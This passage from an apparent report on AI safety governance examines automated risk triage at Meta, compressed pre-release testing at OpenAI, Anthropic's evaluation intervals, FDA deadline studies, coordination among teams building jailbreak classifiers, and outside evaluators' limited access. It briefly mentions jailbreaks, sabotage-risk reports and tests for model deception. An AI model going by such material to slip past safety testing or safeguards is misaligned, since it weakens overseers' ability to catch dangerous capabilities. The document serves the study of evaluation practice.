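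Quality did not fall on the measures available to He and colleagues. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it cannot rule out slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. The study also had no data on outages or security incidents.

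It is also one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a wider survey of developers, found that those who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. The tools may still help, since the most overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt them.

The study's findings apply best to work that resembles code review, such as checking training environments or the changes that AI agents make to a lab's own software. They apply poorly to decisions about releasing a model, because a lab makes few of them, each draws on many kinds of evidence, and the people involved know that the stakes are high. The reassuring part of the result also applies less well than the rest, because a bad code change often breaks something within days and a developer can reverse it, while a dangerous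 ability that testers missed may go unnoticed until someone uses it.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta is the best-known case of a technology company using both automation and triage for risk decisions. Its reviews cover changes to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp, so they differ from tests of frontier models. Meta has had to review products for privacy since a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission.

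Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported for NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Previously, a change could not reach billions of users until risk assessors had approved it. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself then verifies that it has met those requirements. A person reviews the project if it involves new risks or the team asks for feedback, but the product team decides whether that review is needed.

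Current and former employees objected that faster launches with less scrutiny would lead to more harm. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch. He accepted that automation could streamline reviews, but thought quality would suffer if Meta pushed it too far. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy employee, was more favourable, arguing that people have limited capacity and that AI could remove duplicated effort, provided humans checked it.

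Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. Yet according to the internal documents, it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Both accounts can be true if most changes in those areas are trivial, as many probably are. But then the scheme's safety depends almost entirely on correctly identifying the trivial changes.

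In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told staff that technology could now handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the reported number of job cuts above 100, and CPO Magazine noted that some of those affected had worked on AI safety. Automation is supposed to give experts more time for hard cases, but if a company cuts its experts in proportion to the work it automates, each hard case gets the same attention as before, and fewer people are available to notice when the software mislabels something.

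Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, described a somewhat more cautious arrangement, in which AI usually makes a first pass and experts check it for accuracy. He wrote that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and wants manual processes to be the fallback. He claimed better results but gave no error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the critics were right.

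### When the risk label is wrong

Wrongly labelling an item low-risk removes the chance to spot a problem that even a tired reviewer would have had, and it does so for the items that most needed a close look. Meta has published no figures for estimating how often this happens, so this example uses invented ones. Out of 1,000 proposed changes, 40 carry a serious risk. The sorting system flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

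| | Serious risk | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a person | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| Approved automatically | 4 | 912 | 916 |

The workload has fallen by more than 90 per cent, and 99.6 per cent of the automatic approvals were correct, but four serious risks have been released without human review. If auditors pick 50 of the 916 automatic approvals at random, they have only about a 20 per cent chance of including any of the four. They would need to check about 400 for a 90 per cent chance.

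Triage can still be the better choice. Suppose reviewers with enough time catch 95 per cent of the serious risks they see. They would miss about two of the 36, which, with the four that triage missed, makes six in total. If the same people had to rush through all 1,000 changes and caught only 70 per cent, they would miss 12. Triage should be compared with the reviews people would actually carry out, which may be closer to the approvals without comment that He and colleagues counted.

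That advantage disappears if the labels get worse. Product teams that fill in their own questionnaires have a reason to choose answers that avoid a delay. An engineer who is unsure whether a feature affects children can tick "no" without lying. If such answers raise the share of serious risks labelled low from 10 to 30 per cent, 12 go out automatically and reviewers miss one or two more, which is slightly worse than the rushed review of everything. A company can limit mislabelling by having someone outside the product team assign the label, and by sorting a project again when its design changes.

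It can also make the sorting more cautious. If the system flagged 98 per cent of serious risks but also 30 per cent of harmless changes, it would miss only about one serious risk, but people would have to review 327 items instead of 84. Nearly nine in ten of the 327 would be false alarms, which encourages reviewers to approve flagged items without checking them properly, as some at Anthropic did with flawed training environments.

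Frontier developers also triage when they use compute thresholds and benchmark comparisons to decide which models get a full assessment. A compute figure is harder to slant than an answer on a questionnaire, but a better training method can produce a dangerous model below the threshold. Labs could estimate how often the sorting fails by fully assessing a few randomly chosen low-tier models, though each lab releases too few models to learn much quickly.

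## Launch dates and shortened testing

Even a model that qualifies for a full assessment may get a hurried one. Most testing happens after training, so a delay in training leaves less time for tests unless the company also moves the launch date. Managers often have reasons to keep the date, such as business partners who have planned around it or a rival that may be about to release a competing model.

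### How a training delay uses up test time

Suppose a company expects to finish training on 1 June and plans to launch on 29 June, which gives its testers 20 working days. If training overruns by two weeks and the launch date stays the same, the testers have 10 working days left.

| Work | Original plan | After the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of dangerous abilities | Days 1–3 | Days 1–3 |
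| Study with human volunteers, alongside other work | Days 4–15 | Dropped |
| Repeat runs and follow-up of odd results | Days 4–10 | Days 4–5 |
| Safeguard fixes and tests of the final checkpoint | Days 11–17 | Days 6–7 |
| Interpretation and decision | Days 18–20 | Days 8–10 |

The delay halves the test period, but the first automated tests and the final interpretation take as long as before, so the time between them falls from 14 days to four. Testers drop the human study first, because volunteers need a certain number of days to attempt the tasks and extra computing power can't shorten that. Repeat runs look optional once a first run has produced a score, even though a model's answers vary and one run can miss an ability. Testers may also skip most tests of the final checkpoint and assume that results from an earlier version still hold. The quick automated tests remain, but they are least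 adequate for a model close to a capability threshold.

Delays at any earlier stage also shorten testing. If three stages each have a one-in-three chance of finishing a week late, and the delays are independent, testing loses at least a week in about 70 per cent of launches, even though each stage is usually on time. Early finishes may not make up for this, because a training team with a week to spare can use it to improve the model further.

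### OpenAI's test times in 2024 and 2025

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. That July, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that some safety staff had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before testing began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party.

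A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team replied that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". He had expected this, and in April he and the company's leaders agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team held dry runs in the weeks before launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

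These preparations probably saved several days, since nobody had to look for evaluators after the model arrived. The fallback version also let leaders keep the launch date without releasing a model that had failed. But the plan covered only an alarming result, and an ambiguous one would have left leaders with the same hard decision and very little time to make it. Dry runs do not help experts interpret results faster, so the advisory group's short window is at least as worrying as the single week of tests.

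That week covered only the evaluations under the framework. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes external red-teaming from early March to late June, so roughly two months of it came before the May launch. Held said that OpenAI had initially delayed some multimedia features to continue its safety work, which may explain why testing continued after the launch.

City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI now gave evaluators days, sometimes less than a week, to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this reckless, and some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI said it still prioritised safety, and pointed to its automated tools and its tests of near-final models.

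The comparison with GPT-4 probably overstates how much scrutiny has declined. GPT-4 was a large step beyond its predecessor, while some later releases were modest updates. Software can also now do in hours some of the work that took people days. But automation does little to shorten studies with human volunteers, and tests of a near-final model are reassuring only if later changes to it were small.

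Both reports concern models that OpenAI has since replaced and a process it has since changed. There appears to be no comparable public figure for how long OpenAI's staff had to test a 2026 model such as Astra. The Frontier Model Forum's time ranges describe typical assessments, not particular launches.

Some evidence suggests that safety evaluation now takes more work. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but was unwilling to rely on such subjective assessments alone, so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The week that was just long enough for GPT-4o's tests would be a poor guide to how long such analysis takes.

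### Anthropic's testing intervals

A recurring deadline can reduce the quality of testing even when no launch is near. Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. It also required one every three months, to catch improvements from further training and better tools. After missing that interval by three days in 2024, the company extended it to six months. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's explanation that the shorter cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

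If one round of evaluations takes a team six weeks, four rounds a year leave 28 weeks for other work and two rounds leave 40. The team could use the extra 12 weeks to fix weaknesses like those Anthropic had just found in its own tests. But a sudden improvement in a model could go unnoticed for twice as long.

The post called the new rule weaker than the old one, though it accepted six months as fine for now. It objected mainly to the wording, which said Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months had passed since the last comprehensive assessment and, if so, carry out another. Anthropic could check after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, leaving more than six months between assessments without breaking the rule. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that it did commit Anthropic to an assessment at least every six months. A member of the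 non-profit SaferAI described the whole revised policy as weaker and vaguer.

One commenter defended the change, arguing that the old rule's deadline for finishing the evaluations was awkward when nobody knew how long they would take. A deadline for starting them gives testers no reason to cut a round short, but it also allows the round to drag on.

The critics are right that Anthropic weakened its commitment, since it promised to test less often, but the change was still reasonable in 2024. The employee conceded that Anthropic had significantly underestimated what its models could do, but said they were far enough below the thresholds that the risk of crossing one was low. The post's author agreed, but worried about what would happen once models became more dangerous and progress sped up. At that point, a test from some time in the past six months would be a poor substitute for testing the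 final model before release. However, the author recognised that testing just before release delays the release, which gives a lab an incentive to rush.

Anthropic's Risk Reports still follow a regular cycle, but the current policy adds updates on individual models between reports. These updates matter because an important model may arrive when no report is due. The company refined the rules for the updates in May 2026.

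### Evidence from drug approvals

The best measurements of how deadlines affect a safety review come from drug regulation. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency aims to decide on 90 per cent of applications by a deadline. The deadline for a standard drug was 12 months and fell to ten in 1997. For a priority drug, which offers a significant advance over existing treatments, it is six months.

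These deadlines clearly changed when reviewers made their decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. The approval rate then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. Before the law, the rate did not peak in the sixth month. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did, which is hard to explain except as an effect of the deadline.

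Researchers still disagree about whether the rush made drugs less safe. In a March 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs. They found that 14 per cent of the drugs approved near a deadline were later withdrawn from the market for safety reasons or given a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, compared with 3 per cent of the rest.

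The FDA could not reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, said the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. If so, drugs approved near the deadline are the normal case, and the rest are an unusual comparison group.

Carpenter answered in July with a 151-page memo and his raw data. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said that the FDA's own records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 per cent of 226 others. That is only about 13 drugs against 11, so a few coding errors can change the result a lot. Before the corrections, the near-deadline rate was nearly five times the other rate;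 afterwards, it was three times as high. The 88 drugs are 28 per cent of the sample, far below the vast majority that Throckmorton described, so the two sides were probably counting differently.

The 2012 study revisited the question using 337 drugs from the period after the law. For drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times those for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The study adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because reviewers near a deadline have too little time to deliberate on warning labels and on how to manage known risks.

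Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that Carpenter and colleagues had ignored obvious differences between the drugs and used data with several clear errors. After correcting both problems, Schick and colleagues found no robust or statistically significant link. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported on a later study in which FDA researchers examined more than 200 drugs and also found that closeness to the deadline did not predict warnings or withdrawals. But only 11 of those drugs left the market for safety reasons, too few to rule out a real effect.

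A 2017 study of 222 drugs by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA, supported Carpenter's view. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that drugs approved near a deadline had a higher rate of later safety events. The researchers counted 123 events, including FDA safety communications. Together, these studies make some loss of safety likely, but its size is very uncertain.

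Reviewers also rush when no formal deadline exists. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected 3,312 drug approvals from the US and 4,871 from Europe and Asia, starting in 1980. December accounted for 15 per cent of approvals in the US and 21 per cent elsewhere, compared with the 8 per cent or so expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also bunched at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the US and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. The researchers knew of no formal target that would produce this pattern, and the FDA counts its yearly output to the end of September, not December. They concluded that reviewers were trying to finish pending work before a natural break.

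Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reported adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved at other times in the same year. The estimate is statistically significant in the European data but only weakly so in the American data. The excess was larger when December was busier. In the US, a rise of nine percentage points in December's share of the year's approvals was associated with 10 per cent more reports for each December drug. Cohen and colleagues checked several other explanations and found that December drugs were no more novel than others, and that companies did not seem to time their applications to reach reviewers at the end of the year.

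Counts of adverse effects are a rough measure because a popular drug produces more reports than a rarely used one. The study still found the effect after adjusting for the size of the US market. Its estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year depends on many further assumptions and leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

The findings on December are more relevant to AI, because a launch date is also a target that an organisation sets for itself. The comparison is otherwise loose. Drug reviewers read evidence that companies have gathered over years of trials, so haste mainly shortens their deliberation. AI testers have to produce much of their evidence after the model arrives, and if they are rushed they may never produce it. The FDA also doesn't sell the drugs it approves, whereas a developer earns money from the model its own staff are testing.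 Both differences suggest that deadlines could do more damage in AI.

However, a developer can add safeguards to a hosted model, or withdraw it, much faster than a regulator can recall a drug. A developer also releases too few models to repeat these analyses on its own record, and counts of reported harm would help little in assessing the risk of a rare catastrophe.

### Letting the launch date move

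If a company announces a launch date only after the test results arrive, a late training run cannot shorten testing, but partners and sales staff get little notice. A compromise is to tie the launch date to when testers receive the checkpoint, for example by setting it at least 20 working days later. In the June example, the two-week delay would then move the launch to 13 July without shortening the tests.

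Time reserved for testing also needs protection from the training team, since two more weeks of training will nearly always look useful. The company can require explicit approval from someone outside that team before anyone uses test days for training, and it can restart part of the test period if the checkpoint changes substantially. Reserving this time costs money because a finished model earns nothing until it is released, and a manager who has seen several test periods pass without a serious finding will be tempted to shorten the next one.

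Testers can also do the slow work during training. They might run a study with volunteers on an intermediate checkpoint, then use quick tests to see how far the final version has moved beyond it. GPT-4o's red-teamers started during training, and Anthropic's original rule on effective compute applied in the middle of a run. If testers find a dangerous ability in an early checkpoint, the company still has months to prepare safeguards. Finding none is much weaker evidence about the final model, which may acquire the ability later, so early testing shortens the final round but cannot replace it.

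Cohen and colleagues proposed a "holding tank" for drugs, in which approvals from a busy period would get a second look before they took effect. They also suggested capping each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months. They reported no trial of either idea. A cap makes little sense for a lab with a few major launches a year, but a lab could easily wait a week after a hurried approval while new reviewers check the evidence. The fallback version that OpenAI prepared for GPT-4o is also worth copying, because it lets a company keep a public date without releasing the new model.

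Developers did move some launch dates in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported in August that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI then paused some other work on its models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were advancing faster than safety and alignment.

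Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Since April, its policy has stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause even when not required to. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments in August, and in November it postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model.

These decisions are good evidence that leaders will move a launch date when a test result or an incident alarms them, but weaker evidence about the ordinary case, in which training finishes two weeks late and nobody has found anything wrong. Leaders then have no alarming result to justify a delay, partly because nobody has yet run the tests that might have produced one.

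Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that labs should slow down by giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than by setting a fixed delay. That approach would also work for ordinary launches, provided that a lab decides what counts as enough before the schedule comes under pressure. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend partly on market pressure. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock-market listings, which would give investors a stake in launch dates.

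## Coordination between teams

Testers with twenty working days set aside for testing can still lose many of them to waiting. The checkpoint may be ready but stored on a system they cannot access, and the engineer who could grant access may reasonably be prioritising repairs to a product that customers are using. The task can stall even when everyone involved is competent and willing, because of how the company has divided the work.

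### Three kinds of dependence

The sociologist James Thompson, in *Organizations in Action* (1967), distinguished three ways in which parts of an organisation depend on each other. Under pooled dependence, teams exchange no work but draw on the same resources and contribute to the same result. A lab's biology and cybersecurity testers may never speak, yet both need computing time and test infrastructure, and a failure by either leaves a gap in the system card. Under sequential dependence, one team's output is the next team's input. Testers have to wait for a checkpoint, and the experts who interpret results have to wait for the testers.

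Under reciprocal dependence, work passes back and forth between teams. For example, red-teamers find a way round a filter and engineers change it. The red-teamers then have to test it again, because the change may have opened another gap or begun to block harmless requests.

Thompson said to manage pooled dependence with standard rules, sequential dependence with a schedule, and reciprocal dependence with direct conversation. Each method takes more effort than the one before. A schedule works badly for reciprocal work because nobody knows in advance how many rounds it will take.

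Suppose red-teamers need two days to attack a filter, engineers need two days to change it and the infrastructure team needs one day to install the new version. Three rounds take 15 working days. If the work also waits a day at each of the three handovers in each round, the total rises to 24 days. Nobody is working on the problem for nine of those days, even though no team takes more than two days per round.

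Testing and training also depend on each other, even if the project plan shows one following the other. A training team can use a finding only while it still has time to change the data or the rewards, and any such change produces a new checkpoint to test. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. Eleven described red-teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release. By then, a finding that called the basic design into question meant expensive rework. One contractor recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of testing, that the red team should let the defenders win.

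### What happens as more teams join

If a release needs work from six teams, and each is on time 90 per cent of the time, the chance that all six are on time is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. For the release to be on time 90 per cent of the time, each team would have to be on time more than 98 per cent of the time. A manager who checks the teams one by one sees six good records and no obvious cause for the late releases.

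The calculation assumes that the release needs all six teams, that the schedule has no slack and that the teams' delays are independent. Delays in a lab often share a cause, such as a fault in the computing cluster. The release would be on time 90 per cent of the time if all six teams were always late together, and 40 per cent of the time if their delays never overlapped. If delays are independent and the schedule has enough slack to absorb any one late team, the chance of an on-time release rises from 53 to 89 per cent.

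The number of possible links between teams also grows quickly. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n teams, so six teams have 15 and twelve have 66. Brooks applied the same formula to people on a software project. It measures the coordination needed only if every team must deal directly with every other and each link takes the same effort. Most pairs of teams in a lab have little to discuss, so 66 is an upper limit for twelve teams. However, it may be that nobody knows in advance which teams will need to coordinate on a new model.

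### Jailbreak protection at Anthropic

Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its protections, shows how many teams a single safeguard can involve. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, described it in February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of that voluntary policy. The aim was to stop novices from using the company's models to help make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers developed classifiers to block such requests, but Anthropic also needed people to:

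- build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers;
- keep those systems fast and cheap without weakening the classifiers;
- update the systems whenever the classifiers changed;
- deal with complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked;
- decide which customers could have an exemption;
- make sure that partners offering the models on other platforms applied the same rules and ran the same classifiers.

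The six groups had different managers and priorities, and they disagreed about what was dangerous. Their tasks also conflicted, since a cheaper classifier may miss more attacks and a stricter one may produce more complaints. Good work by five groups could be wasted if the sixth did nothing, because an attacker needs only one unprotected route to the model.

The Responsible Scaling Officer coordinated the work. Staff brought the officer into decisions across the company that might affect the goal, and the officer met regularly with people from many departments. Karnofsky, an adviser who reported to the officer, answered teams' questions about what they had to do to meet the policy.

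He gives much of the credit to the goal being public. Everyone knew that the company's leaders had committed themselves to strong protection, so a team that put that commitment at risk through action or delay could expect objections and perhaps an appeal to senior managers. A published report on the safeguards had a similar effect. Writing it brought together information from many teams and exposed weaknesses. Later, when someone proposed an exemption or a change to the classifiers, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update.

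Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something very like its policy. Nobody can test this against an Anthropic without a policy, and he is not a neutral judge. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he led the development of version 3.0, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also notes. That version relies on a published roadmap of safety goals, so his account of a public goal working supports his own design. His less flattering remarks are more convincing, such as his admission that he felt pressure over risk findings and his doubts about whether jailbreak protection deserved so much of the company's energy.

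Staff agreed less about what the same policy required for security. Some thought that Anthropic's "ASL-3" security standard required it to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Others thought the standard did not cover such insiders. Karnofsky considers the broader standard unrealistic in the time the company had. He thinks it probably met the narrower standard even without one of its largest security projects, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Engineers who agreed on the technical facts could therefore still have disagreed about whether that project was essential. Karnofsky regards the project as a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on a few prominent measures drew effort away from many smaller improvements.

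A public goal brings teams together only if they understand it in the same way. In its report on the safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that its requirement to withstand persistent attempts at misuse could reasonably be read in several ways, and it stated which reading it had used. Writing down an interpretation takes little effort, and it helps most if teams see it before they start. When Anthropic drew up its new roadmap, staff asked who would have to contribute to each goal and whether those people thought it achievable. Such a conversation also lets teams find out early if they understand a goal differently.

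### What company staff report

Karnofsky describes one company from the inside, while interview studies cover many more companies. Most of these studies concern fairness, privacy and similar questions about AI products, rather than tests of frontier models for catastrophic risks.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations, starting in late 2019. Eleven of the practitioners did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Work was lost because nobody was sure who was responsible for it, and people shared information mainly through personal relationships. Whether a warning reached the right team could easily depend on whether the person who noticed the problem knew someone there.

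Even when the right people meet, they may not be able to use each other's results. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. Engineers tended to measure a model's outputs, while designers and product managers looked at how it affected users. Some participants organised joint evaluation meetings to connect the two. One data scientist's company had repeatedly rejected a fairness checklist, so the team added its questions to a privacy form that everyone already had to complete before a launch. Most employers ignored this work in annual performance reviews, which left it to a few motivated people, some of whom did it in their spare time.

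*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a more recent review, covers 161 studies published up to August 2025. Since 2023, researchers have found more specialised roles and formal procedures, so the reliance on volunteers that Rakova and colleagues described is partly out of date. But evaluators still often had to work within timelines and budgets set by model developers or product teams, which left time only for superficial checks. Technical staff struggled to explain their results to managers and compliance staff, who struggled to translate policies into instructions engineers could follow.

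The review also shows how thin the evidence is. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, only three observed people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. The studies are good evidence that staff in many companies experience these problems, but they provide little evidence of how many tests a company loses as a result, or which remedy would recover the most.

Better coordination may not solve everything, because some of the difficulty may come from the technology rather than from how companies organise themselves. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of 19 practitioners who evaluate products built on language models, found similar challenges in start-ups and Fortune 500 companies, and attributed them to the current state of the technology. Even testers and engineers who sit side by side may not know which change to a model would correct a bad answer. The sample is small,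 and the researchers collected their data between February and May 2025.

### Coordinators, shared tools and embedded testers

A coordinator reduces the number of links that teams have to maintain. If every pair among twelve teams held a half-hour call each week, with one person from each side, the calls would take 66 hours of staff time. If each team spoke only to a coordinator, they would take 12 hours, six of them the coordinator's. The saving disappears if the coordinator leaves out something that a team needed to know. A coordinator who handles every question can also become the bottleneck. If it is unclear who may decide when teams disagree, the coordinator can only arrange further discussion.

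The evidence on coordinators is favourable but weak, because it comes largely from people who did the job. Deng and colleagues (2023) add the practical argument that someone usually ends up coordinating anyway. A company can give that person time and recognition, or it can depend on a volunteer who may leave.

Shared test infrastructure removes the need for some requests between teams. If every new checkpoint appears automatically in a standard test system, testers do not have to ask the training team for a copy or wait for an engineer to set it up. A shared resource that standard rules can govern replaces the handover between two teams, and in Thompson's scheme this form of coordination takes the least effort. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues more generally that good red-teaming needs infrastructure that crosses organisational boundaries. However, a fault in a shared system affects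 everyone who uses it, as when one error in Anthropic's training software affected three models. A similar fault in a shared test system could give several teams the same wrong result, which their agreement would then appear to confirm.

Companies can also embed testers in the teams that build models. Thompson expected organisations to group people with reciprocal dependence together first, because they need to talk to each other the most. If the red-teamers, engineers and infrastructure staff in the earlier example were on one team and picked up each other's work immediately, their three rounds would take 15 days instead of 24.

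Embedding testers in a development team reduces their independence. They may answer to the manager responsible for the launch date, and may gradually adopt the team's assumptions. A participant in the study by Ren and colleagues argued that red-teamers who know how developers trained a model look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. His argument is plausible, but he was a university researcher, and the study did not measure whether embedded testers find fewer faults. Ren and colleagues themselves recommend red-teaming throughout development. Testers can start early and work alongside developers every day while reporting to a separate evaluation manager, who sets their priorities and reviews their performance.

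The case for embedding testers in model teams is strongest for safeguard testing, where rounds are frequent and a separate group can check the final version by repeating the attacks. It is weaker for judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because that finding can stop a launch and may be hard for outsiders to verify. Labs could also rotate embedded testers between teams before they absorb too many of one team's assumptions, though testers would lose some of the working knowledge that made them faster each time they moved.

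## Outside evaluators: access, time and dependence

Handovers are harder when the testers work for another organisation. Outside evaluators and the developer's engineers have no manager in common, and before release only the developer can supply the model. Developers still invite outside evaluators because a team with its own methods may find what the company's staff missed.

### The steps of an outside test

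Outside evaluators work under contract, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements. Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement and need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. Anything they learn from a model counts as confidential if OpenAI has not released that model by the time they want to publish. They may therefore have to stay silent about a worrying finding if OpenAI shelves the model, though in one excerpt the duty of confidentiality ends after two years for anything that is not a trade secret. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, in money or free use of its models, and promises that payment never depends on the results, though some decline payment.

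The developer decides which checkpoint to share and when. METR received an early checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 one week before its release in 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside testers of its later model o3 had early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

Outside evaluators usually need more than the public version of a model, because that version refuses many dangerous requests. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the UK AI Security Institute asks developers for a version that answers everything, a way to switch safeguards on and off, and the ability to train the model further. Evaluators testing for deception also want the raw chain of thought. OpenAI supplies public or production-ready versions by default and grants deeper access when a test requires it.

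While the tests run, evaluators rely on the developer to keep the connection working, raise usage limits and explain odd behaviour. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and supplied a draft of an internal review and five passages it had withheld from the public version (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). A three-day wait for an answer does little harm in a two-month review, but it uses up much of a one-week test.

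Evaluators may also have to wait to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. OpenAI says it checks such reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw, because attackers can read the report too. It is harder to defend for a finding about a model's general behaviour, because customers may already be using the model by the time they learn of the finding.

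Evaluators can speed up only the parts of the process they control. The UK institute designs, reviews and approves its experiments and drafts the results report before it receives a model, so that its staff can begin testing as soon as they have access.

### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026 some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they had far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and that connection capped how much they could use it. Costs were also rising because larger tests need more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid against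 the Russian and North Korean governments.

Most of these testers are anonymous, and Axios does not say how many there were or which models they tested. Their account is good evidence that very short tests happen, but it cannot show how common such tests are. METR had publicly made a similar complaint a year earlier. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR evaluated o3 in "a relatively short time", with only simple software to help the model use tools, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

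The UK institute estimated in 2024 that automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and report the results. Tests that include manual work take one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming or a study with human volunteers can take several weeks. Software has probably shortened some of these times since. Even so, an evaluator with five days is mostly limited to automated tests, and the institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from those alone.

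Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traced the problem to companies granting access voluntarily. As a result, he told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who objects to a three-day window may get no access next time. Chan saw short tests, limited connections and expensive benchmarks as consequences of this dependence. Dependence explains the first two well but the third less well, since longer tasks need more computing power whoever controls the model, although a developer can pay for it.

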